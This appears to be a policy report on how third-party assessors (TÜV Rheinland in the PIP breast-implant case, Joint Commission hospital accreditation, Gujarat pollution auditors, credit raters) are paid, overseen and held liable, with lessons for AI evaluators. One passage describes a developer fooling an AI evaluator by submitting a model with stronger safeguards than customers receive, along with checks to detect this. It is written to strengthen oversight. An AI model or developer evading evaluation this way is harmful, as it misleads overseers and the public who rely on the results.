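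The court corrected the dates from which TÜV Rheinland was held responsible. The Aix judges had chosen April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris judges had chosen September 2006, almost two years after the auditors could have seen that PIP had stopped buying the approved gel. The court sent the Aix case to Lyon to reconsider the damages.

The €3,000 payments were advances for anxiety, and final awards have been larger. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, €16,555 on average. Implant Register reported in January 2024 that a court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay over €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, about the same average per person. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more Cour de cassation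 decisions from 2024 on a certifier's liability for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect.

If all 400,000 women received €16,555 each, the bill would be about €6.6 billion, more than twice the €2.98 billion in group revenue reported in TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026). The real bill will probably be far smaller, because many women never sued or can't prove which implant they had. But an assessor's potential liability can still far exceed its fee.

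### How Europe changed its device rules

The European Commission responded in 2013, well before the courts had settled who was liable, by recommending that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a national authority examine a notified body. Until then, a country could designate a weak notified body largely on its own judgment, even though that body's certificates were valid across the EU.

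The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. During these audits, the notified body must test a sample of devices or take one from the production line. For the riskiest devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials matches the number of finished products, a comparison that would have caught PIP. A lead auditor normally can't attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which should limit the kind of closeness the French court criticized.

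*Medizinprodukte*, an open letter from TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, objects that the Commission's latest reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members sell those audits, so they have money at stake. Still, announced visits alone seem unlikely to catch a manufacturer that hides evidence before the auditors arrive.

An AI developer could deceive an evaluator in a similar way, by giving it a model with stronger safeguards than customers get. The evaluator could check for this by opening an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and repeating some of its tests there. It could also ask for records that link the model it tested to the one on sale, and neither check requires much new science.

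### Suing an assessor in the United States

Many American courts start from section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. It applies to someone who performs a service for one party and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect other people or their property. If that person does the work carelessly and somebody else suffers physical harm, the injured party can sue in any of three situations:

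- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The assessor had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
- The client or the injured person relied on the assessor's work, and this led to the harm.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this reasoning to UL, which had examined and listed the design of a fire extinguisher that later exploded and injured someone. The court refused to dismiss the negligence claim against UL before trial, finding that a laboratory can owe a duty of care to someone who never hired it. It did not find that UL had been careless.

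*FNS Mortgage v. Pacific General Group* (1994) is closer to this report's subject because the defendant both set standards and assessed products. The International Association of Plumbing and Mechanical Officials wrote a plumbing code that many local governments adopted, and it also listed products that met its requirements. A property owner sued over defective plastic pipe that the association had listed. The trial court ended the claim against the association, but a California appeal court revived it, holding that the association had to take reasonable care over its listings. As in *Hempstead*, the court decided only that the claim could go ahead.

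The decision mostly concerns listing products, so it doesn't make everyone who writes a standard liable for each accident under it. New Jersey's highest court went further in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The association wrote standards for blood banks and also inspected and accredited the banks. A patient caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, after the association had declined to recommend a screening test that might have excluded some infected donors. The court held that the association owed him a duty of care, partly because blood banks and governments relied so heavily on its standards. An organization that both writes an AI standard and certifies against it might therefore face claims that it applied the standard carelessly or that it left something important out of the standard.

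These cases don't guarantee that somebody harmed by an AI system could sue its evaluator. Section 324A covers injuries and damaged property, so it would not help much with a lost job or leaked personal data. Reliance may also be hard to prove. PIP knew what was in its implants, so it wasn't relying on TÜV Rheinland, and few patients would have read an audit report. The French court addressed this by treating the safety mark as a reason for users in general to trust the product. An American claimant might have a better chance by showing that the developer released a model because an evaluator had approved it.

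An evaluator's contract with a developer can limit what the developer may claim from the evaluator, but it generally can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. The contract can still define what the evaluator agreed to do, so an evaluator that agreed only to test a model's hacking skills has a good defense if someone is harmed by the model's medical advice.

### When a competitor sues the standard setter

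A misused standard can hurt competitors as well as users, who are the main victims of a careless certificate. The leading American case is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society (ASME) is a nonprofit that publishes a boiler safety code, which most states had adopted into law. Hydrolevel, which made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, had begun to win customers from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller.

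A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a question to send to ASME. The chairman then drafted the reply, which ASME sent on its letterhead. It implied that a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

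ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court still held it liable under antitrust law because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The court reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse of its name and would try harder to do so if it were liable.

An official interpretation of a standard can help the standard setter's own client pass, but in *Hydrolevel* an interpretation made a competitor's product appear to fail. ASME's volunteers acted for their employers. A standard setter that sells assessments might have its own financial reason to do the same to a rival assessor or a rival's client. The claimant would still have to show harm to competition, and an honest mistake would not normally be enough.

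Antitrust claimants can usually recover three times their loss, but a 2004 US law lets a standards organization limit this to the actual loss by notifying the government of its activities. The protection is for organizations that use a consensus process, like the one behind UL's established standards. A company that writes its own AI requirements in private would probably not qualify, which seems a reasonable incentive to include outsiders.

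### What the AI bills would change

Lawmakers can override these general rules. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws and bills on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI evaluators that a government has designated or licensed. Some of these measures would protect the evaluator from lawsuits, and others would help the developer it assesses.

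Under the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, licensed IVOs would audit frontier models twice a year for catastrophic risks and could be sued only for willful misconduct. With a rule like this, the women with PIP implants would probably have recovered nothing from TÜV Rheinland. The French courts found that its auditors had missed an obvious anomaly and played down problems, but did not find that they knew about the gel.

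Connecticut's law of May 2026 helps the developer instead. It sets up a pilot program with up to five IVOs, and a company whose system passes can use the verification to help defend itself in civil cases, as "evidentiary support" in the wording Kalkar and colleagues quote. This benefit seems fairly modest, since a company can often point to a good independent assessment anyway, and a claimant can reply that the assessment was poor or covered something else.

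Under an early version of California's SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model before the model injured someone or damaged property, according to the digest of the California Senate's *SB 813* (2025). The injured person could have rebutted this presumption, but would usually have known far less than the developer about how the company had built and tested the model. The bill stalled in committee in May 2025. Kalkar and colleagues describe the version enacted in September 2026 as a voluntary scheme for designating IVOs, and mention no such presumption.

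Legal protection for either the developer or the evaluator is easier to defend than protection for both. If a certificate helps a developer in court, the developer will want one that is easy to get, and fear of being sued is one of the few things that discourages the evaluator from offering it. If only the evaluator is protected, an injured person can still sue the developer. If both are protected, a carelessly issued certificate could shield the developer without making the evaluator liable, and the injured person would bear much of the loss.

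### Whether AI evaluators should be liable

Liability gives an assessor a financial reason to report findings its client won't like. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, and the patients who received PIP's implants had no say in how the auditors worked. Lawsuits gave those patients some influence, but only after the audits. They also gave judges a reason to examine the auditors' conduct in detail, which accreditation reviews and peer evaluations may never do.

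Lawsuits discipline certifiers slowly, however. TÜV Rheinland was still losing cases in 2024, 14 years after the fraud's discovery and almost 20 after the audit that should have exposed it. Auditors deciding how hard to press a client may not worry much about a judgment that will come after they retire. Unannounced visits and rotating lead auditors probably do more than the threat of lawsuits to change how auditors work day to day.

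The size of the potential damages is a bigger objection for AI. TÜV Rheinland is a multibillion-euro group, whereas Kalkar and colleagues expect IVOs to range from established firms to individual consultants. They also describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act against risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A small evaluator could not pay even a few percent of that, so the threat of a larger award would not make it more careful. It might leave the market or be unable to buy insurance. The evaluators that remained would be large firms, perhaps with other services to sell to the same developers.

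Fear of lawsuits might also lead an evaluator to test only what it can measure with confidence, refuse to give an overall opinion, and fill its report with disclaimers. Some of this narrowness is healthy. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a stated version and use of a system, and they want evaluators to be able to conclude that they had too little evidence. But an evaluator might also leave out a worrying but uncertain result because a court could later treat it as a warning sign that the evaluator failed to pursue.

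Keeping liability for carelessness but capping the damages, perhaps at an amount that evaluators must insure, would be a better and less crude answer to these problems than full immunity. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how an evaluator works before covering it, and small evaluators would know the most they could lose. Courts would judge an evaluator by what a competent one would have done with the same access. An evaluator that asked for records and was refused could cite the request in its defense, which is a good reason to adopt Kalkar and colleagues' proposal that evaluators document such requests.

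Lawmakers could also treat suits by developers differently from suits by injured users. A developer might sue over an unfavorable report, claiming that it was wrong and cost the company sales. Immunity from such suits, at least for findings made in good faith, would help evaluators publish unfavorable results. An injured user would sue over a favorable report. Immunity there would mostly protect evaluators who approve carelessly, and an evaluator paid by the developer already has enough reasons to approve.

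## The Joint Commission: hospital standards, accreditation and consulting in one group

The Joint Commission, a private American nonprofit, writes standards for hospitals and charges them for inspections against those standards. It also controls another nonprofit, Joint Commission Resources, which sells advice on how to pass the inspections. Professional and industry bodies founded the Joint Commission in 1951, and two of them, the American Hospital Association and the American College of Surgeons, still had seats on its board in 2006.

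Hospitals care about passing largely because of Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. To show that it meets them, a hospital can pass a state agency's inspection or be accredited by a private organization approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS treats an accredited hospital as meeting the conditions, which is called "deemed status". According to CMS (2026), nine organizations have this approval, and they inspect more than 9,000 hospitals and other healthcare providers a year.

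"Accreditation" means something different in hospitals than in product testing. Hospital accreditation is a judgment about the hospital itself, so it corresponds to certifying a product such as a toaster. CMS is closer to an accreditor in the product-testing sense, because it decides which organizations are fit to inspect hospitals.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) reports that about three quarters of American hospitals pay for accreditation and that the Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market. Congress helped it gain that share in 1965 by writing its status as an accreditor into the Medicare statute, which meant CMS could not withdraw that status however poor the inspections were. Congress ended this privilege in 2008, and the Joint Commission now has to apply, like its competitors, for approval that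 lasts up to six years.

The Joint Commission's standards must be at least as strict as Medicare's conditions. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule issued in June, will require every approved organization to include Medicare's own wording as a minimum, though each may add its own requirements. Outsiders can therefore compare part of the private standard with a public text, which they can't do with UL 3115.

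### The firewall between inspectors and consultants

The Joint Commission set up its consulting affiliate in 1986 and wrote the first firewall rules a year later. It tightened them considerably from 2003, after accounting scandals had made auditors' independence a political issue. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), a report by Congress's investigative agency, describes the rules. Inspectors may not ask whether a hospital has bought advice, and consultants may not tell them. Neither group may suggest that advice will influence the accreditation decision. The consultants have separate offices, telephones and computer systems, and a consultant who is at a hospital when inspectors arrive must leave immediately.

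The affiliate also would not sell hospitals help with challenging the Joint Commission's findings, fixing problems that inspectors had found, or preparing to reapply after being denied accreditation.

The two organizations remained close in other ways. The Joint Commission appointed the affiliate's directors and chief executive, approved its budget and could rewrite its bylaws. A reorganization in 2003 reduced Joint Commission board members' share of the affiliate's board from 7 of 13 seats to 7 of 17, but the Joint Commission gave up little control because it kept the power to overrule that board. The affiliate also published the Joint Commission's manuals and paid it royalties of 4.75% to 9.5% of gross sales. Each year, it handed over to the Joint Commission any assets it didn't need to operate.

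GAO found no serious breach of the firewall, but its evidence was limited. It interviewed 25 employees, and 24 of them knew the rules. None had heard a colleague claim that paying for advice would help a hospital pass. GAO also invited 80 of the affiliate's hospital clients to interviews and spoke with six. It did not examine accreditation decisions, and it warned that the interviews couldn't establish whether anyone had broken the rules.

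The organizations' own checks were also fairly new. Their policies for 2004 and 2005 required the Joint Commission's lawyers to conduct an annual audit, but they never did. An outside firm reviewed the firewall in 2005 and found only minor lapses, such as a shared computer folder that some of the affiliate's publishing staff could open. The firm declined to certify that the firewall protected the accreditation process, because no standard existed for such a review.

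A better test would compare how often state inspectors later find problems that the Joint Commission missed at its consulting clients' hospitals and at other hospitals. If they find more at the clients' hospitals, the Joint Commission's inspectors were probably too lenient there. A higher pass rate among clients than among similar hospitals wouldn't show this, because the advice may have worked. No outsider could make this comparison in 2006, because the client list was confidential and CMS had no authority over the affiliate. Under the June 2026 rule, accrediting organizations must give CMS the names of their consulting clients and the dates of the work, so CMS could make the comparison if it inspected enough of those hospitals again.

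A perfect firewall would keep inspectors from learning which hospitals bought advice, and so from favoring them, but it would not remove the conflict of interest in writing standards. The people who write the standards know that the group sells manuals and consulting. They could make a standard more complicated than necessary, which would give every hospital more reason to buy help. GAO found no evidence that this had happened, though its review did not cover how the Joint Commission writes standards.

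### When state inspectors check the same hospitals

CMS has checked accrediting organizations through validation surveys, in which it sends state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals and compares their findings with the accreditor's. It looks for serious deficiencies, meaning failures, such as poor infection control, that substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or that endanger patients.

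GAO's *Medicare* (2004) examined 500 of these checks from fiscal years 2000 to 2002, all on hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those, or 78%. CMS counted a problem as missed only if it was reasonable to think it had existed when the Joint Commission visited, and the Joint Commission could dispute the finding.

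State inspectors checked about 11,000 individual conditions across the sample and found serious deficiencies in 2% of them, so these figures don't mean that most accredited hospitals were dangerous. The Joint Commission also objected, fairly, that the method gave it no credit for problems that it had found and hospitals had fixed before the state inspectors arrived. GAO deliberately looked at only one kind of disagreement, and state inspectors can miss things too. Still, an inspection that misses the problem at roughly four out of five seriously deficient hospitals does little of what Medicare relies on it to do.

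CMS summarized each organization's performance with a "disparity rate", the share of all hospitals checked where the organization had missed at least one serious deficiency. For the sample of 500 hospitals, the rate is about 25%, which sounds much better than 78%. The measure can make a poor inspector look good because it depends on how many hospitals have serious deficiencies. If only 5% of hospitals had them, an organization that never found any would have a disparity rate of 5%.

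According to CMS, the average disparity rate for hospitals across all approved organizations was 42% in fiscal year 2019, down five percentage points from the year before. The rate was 46% for small rural hospitals with a special Medicare status, 34% for outpatient surgery centers and 8% for home health agencies. The hospital rate isn't strictly comparable with the figure for 2000 to 2002, which covered only the Joint Commission, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away.

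More recent evidence is scarce. CMS suspended these follow-up inspections during the pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)*, posted in September 2025, covers fiscal year 2021, and MLO's *A summary of the CMS report to congress* says the next report will cover 2022 to 2024.

The June 2026 rule also changes the method by having state or federal inspectors accompany the accrediting organization's team, generally one to one, and watch how it works. CMS will score the difference between what the team did and what it should have done, and an organization that scores too low must submit a correction plan, which CMS may publish. This prevents disputes over whether a deficiency appeared between two visits. But the team is likely to be more thorough when government inspectors are watching. The organization won't know in advance which inspections CMS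 will observe, though its team will know once the observers arrive.

The rule deletes the old disparity rate from the regulations, so the main published measure will probably cover how accrediting organizations inspect more than what they miss. CMS can still order a separate inspection of an accredited hospital, and it would do well to keep ordering some, since a team can follow every step of a procedure and still overlook a dangerous ward. An overseer of AI evaluators would face the same choice between watching an evaluator work and repeating the test later without the evaluator. Repeating a test on a model is easier than reinspecting a hospital, provided the developer keeps the version the evaluator examined.

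### Whether accredited hospitals have better outcomes

Missed deficiencies would matter less if accredited hospitals treated patients better. Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections, using more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014. They looked at 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery, and adjusted for patients' age and illnesses and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

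| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' thresholds for statistical significance, and the ratings favored state-inspected hospitals. The difference in medical deaths, 0.4 percentage points, narrowly missed the threshold. If real, it would be a worthwhile benefit of about four lives saved per thousand admissions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

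The study compares two kinds of inspection, so it can't show what would happen if nobody inspected hospitals. Also, 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by the Joint Commission, and statistical adjustment may not remove the effect of such a large difference. Lam and colleagues expected any remaining bias to favor accreditation, because hospitals with more money are more likely to choose it, which makes the lack of a clear benefit more striking.

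Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. The College helped found the Joint Commission, but the argument is reasonable, because an excellent rule about fire doors may have no effect on deaths from pneumonia. He cited a count of 170 statistical studies of accreditation or certification, of which 79% had positive findings and 2% negative ones. In a systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, 15 of 24 studies of patients' outcomes reported benefits and none reported overall harm. These counts give little indication of the size of the benefit, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

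A newer study supports the finding that the choice of accrediting organization makes little difference. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitor DNV on 24 outcomes. It found a significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure, which favored the Joint Commission. With 24 comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

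Inspections may have a short-lived effect. PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018) summarizes research by Barnett, Olenski and Jena on 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected without warning. Patients admitted during the inspections were less likely to die within 30 days than patients admitted in the three weeks before or after, evidently because staff behaved differently under observation. An AI developer might similarly be more careful during an evaluation than after it, which is one reason to ask for records of the months between evaluations.

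### Medicare's limits on consulting

CMS began looking into accrediting organizations' consulting after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in 2017. It asked for comments in 2018, and the 128 replies split about evenly on whether consulting created a conflict of interest. Accrediting organizations and hospitals that bought their advice mostly thought it didn't. Critics pointed out that an organization could overlook problems at a client hospital to make its advice seem effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice.

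CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024 and adopted them, largely as proposed, in the June 2026 rule, which takes effect on 16 June 2027. An accrediting organization or its affiliate may not sell consulting to a hospital:

- before its first inspection of that hospital,
- in the 12 months before the next scheduled inspection, or
- in response to a complaint that the organization has received about the hospital.

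The Joint Commission may sell consulting during the 24 months after an inspection, and at any time to hospitals it doesn't accredit. The rule also requires a firewall, with separate staff and a separate division or company, and forbids inspectors to market the consulting service. CMS can put an organization that breaks the limits under review or withdraw its approval.

"Consulting" here refers only to reviewing a particular hospital through something like a mock inspection, with a written report and help correcting problems before the real inspection. An organization can still offer general education, such as a course on its standards that is open to anyone.

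Some commenters objected that hospitals need help most in the year before an inspection. CMS replied that hospitals can hire someone else, and that advice given soon after an inspection is more likely to produce lasting changes than last-minute coaching. This is sensible as far as it goes, but the permitted period is when hospitals want help with the problems that inspectors have just found, and the Joint Commission's affiliate had refused to sell that help under its 2003 policy. The same organization can now find a problem, sell help fixing it, and return a year or more later to judge whether the fix worked.

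The rule also keeps owners, inspectors and other employees away from inspections of hospitals where they have an interest. It doesn't name board members, although CMS notes that many of them run hospitals that their organization accredits.

### Banning consulting for audit clients

Congress took a stricter approach to financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Many people suspected that Andersen had been lenient with Enron to keep the other work, though the audit fee alone was a strong incentive.

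The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it: bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, running the client's internal audit, management or personnel functions, investment services, and legal or other expert work unrelated to the audit. A new oversight board can add to the list. Most tax advice is still allowed if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand. The ban covers only a firm's own audit clients, so an accounting firm can still have a large consulting business by selling the listed services to other companies.

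A ban is much easier to check than a firewall, because checking a firewall means finding out what employees told each other. Public companies must disclose what they pay their auditors for different kinds of work, so a forbidden contract leaves a record in the accounts of both parties.

It is less clear that the ban improved audits. Most of the useful evidence comes from before the ban, when companies could still buy these services from their auditors. In 2002 the accounting researchers Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from other work were no less willing to warn that a client might go out of business. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that year that companies paying more for such work were more likely to manipulate their reported earnings, but other researchers disputed their methods. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna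 Palmrose and Susan Scholz reported that companies that had bought information systems or internal audit work from their auditor, both since banned by the Act, were not consistently more likely to have to correct their accounts. Companies that had bought tax advice were less likely to do so, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business.

Comparing audits before and after 2002 doesn't settle the question either, because the same Act introduced government-backed inspections of auditors and made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. If audits improved, any of these changes could be the reason.

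The ban may therefore help mostly by raising public confidence and making enforcement easier. Those are still decent reasons to have one, especially if it does little harm. Hospitals wouldn't lose much, because they can choose from many independent consultants, as CMS points out. But few people outside the body that wrote a new AI standard may understand it well enough to advise on it. Even then, the standard setter could publish its guidance for everyone instead of selling private advice to the companies it will assess.

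### AI in hospitals

Hospitals use AI to read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and write up notes. A tool that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients or equipment, and a small hospital can't easily test every product itself. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, universities and companies such as Microsoft and Google, tried to solve this with shared laboratories. In December 2023, people involved in the coalition proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" in the medical journal *JAMA*. The laboratories would test tools on data from varied groups of patients and report how they performed. Two federal health officials co-wrote the article.

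Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large technology companies would help set the rules for their smaller competitors, and that the government might hand part of its regulatory role to the coalition. Some leading hospitals also had a conflict of interest, because they develop and sell AI tools and were obvious candidates to run the laboratories. A hospital that tests a rival's product can learn from it, delay it or give it a lower score. There was still a practical reason to involve large hospitals, which have the patient data that a laboratory would need.

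The coalition published draft rules for certifying laboratories in October 2024. The rules drew on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, and required each laboratory to disclose its commercial ties to developers. A small company would have learned from this disclosure that its competitor was running the test, but would not have gained another laboratory to use. The federal government did not make the network a route to approval, and by 2025 the coalition was putting more of its effort into guidance for hospitals.

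The Joint Commission became its partner that June. In September 2025 they published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It asks hospitals to decide who is accountable for AI, protect patients' data, check tools for bias, monitor them after installation, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially. They said more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. The guidance concerns how a hospital manages AI, so a certified hospital could still use a poor product.

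The planned certification would again combine roles that Medicare has spent years trying to control, with fewer outside checks. The Joint Commission helps write the guidance and would judge hospitals against it, while its affiliate is well placed to sell advice. CMS has no AI requirements to serve as a public minimum, and because the certificate wouldn't count toward deemed status, state inspectors would have no reason to check the results. The new consulting limits probably wouldn't apply to a mock inspection for the AI certificate alone, since CMS wrote them for Medicare accreditation.

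URAC, another nonprofit that accredits healthcare organizations, launched its own health AI accreditation in September 2025. The program has separate tracks for developers and users of AI tools, so URAC can examine a developer's testing as well as a hospital's supervision. URAC also writes the standards it assesses against and charges applicants. A hospital can now choose whichever program looks easier to pass, and neither has follow-up inspections like Medicare's that would show which one misses more problems.

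## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: who chooses and pays the auditor

Manufacturers choose their testing laboratories and pay them directly, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland and American hospitals do with their accreditors. The effect of this arrangement is hard to measure because almost nobody uses a different one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its own auditor, so they created one with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. In their two-year experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), someone else chose and paid the auditors of about half the factories.

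### How factories bought clean reports

Gujarat has a large textile industry and three of India's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these factories hire a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends its report to the factory and the regulator.

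The formal safeguards looked strong. Audit teams had to include qualified engineers and scientists, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. Proposals for AI evaluators contain similar rules on qualifications, rotation and loss of accreditation.

These rules did little good in Gujarat. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Evidently, many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to end the requirement, arguing that the regulator never followed up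 on the audits, but they lost.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them in a treatment group, and the other 240 kept hiring auditors as before. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that firm.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
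- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

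The colleges' own audits covered only a more polluting class of factory, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories in the control group without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

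In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. For 73% of factories, they reported readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the limit, where it passes without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

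The main problem was probably the auditors rather than the advance notice factories had of their visits. Factories in both groups knew when their auditors were coming, as PIP did. They could have run their pollution controls properly on that day, so that even an honest auditor would have recorded less pollution than a surprise visitor. But false reports of compliance fell by about 80% in the treatment group, to roughly 5% of readings, even though factories there had the same warning.

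Better auditors joining the treatment group can't explain the improvement either. Some firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment factory than at a control factory. Some false reporting continued in the treatment group, where auditors put 39% of factories in the band just under the limit for particles, while the colleges put 14% there.

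The treatment factories also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

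The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Likewise, AI developers would probably have little reason to respond to a bad result from an honest evaluation unless a regulator, insurer or customer acted on it.

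The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per factory and brings benefits worth $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which change made the difference

Every treatment factory got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few factories to test the parts separately, and the researchers had good reasons to think that some parts would fail on their own. An auditor who gets a higher fee but isn't checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If someone re-measures the pollution but factories can still choose whom to hire next year, auditors have a reason to be lenient. Assigning auditors at random does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

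Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the rest of the treatment, which gives some evidence of their separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group, just as the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at all the treatment factories at once, so there were no treatment factories without them for comparison. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, so some factories may have had a new auditor when the bonuses began.

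A government that copied only the central pool therefore couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports. Leaving out re-measurement seems riskiest, because the bonuses also depended on it.

### When bond issuers began paying for ratings

Evidence from credit ratings is more specifically about payment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In 2012 the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

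When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees or with weaker credit.

Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the kind of company borrowing can't easily explain this. Which ratings were right is less clear, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974, but that wouldn't explain why ratings rose mainly where S&P had more to gain. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

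Payment and choice are hard to separate here too, because an issuer that pays an agency can also take its business elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Charging investors instead of issuers would not be easy to copy for AI, because millions of people could read and benefit from an evaluation of a widely used model without paying for it.

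### How the PCAOB oversees financial auditors

The United States let companies keep hiring their own financial auditors, but in 2002 Congress created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to check the auditors' work. The same law restricted auditors' consulting. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects those firms and can fine them. Public companies and brokers must pay it a fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, approves its budget.

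The fee pays for overseeing auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Three former SEC chairmen argued that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but the law didn't require it. The PCAOB's inspections are therefore more like the colleges' visits in Gujarat than the central pool. The comparison is loose, because PCAOB inspectors review an auditor's evidence and don't audit the company again.

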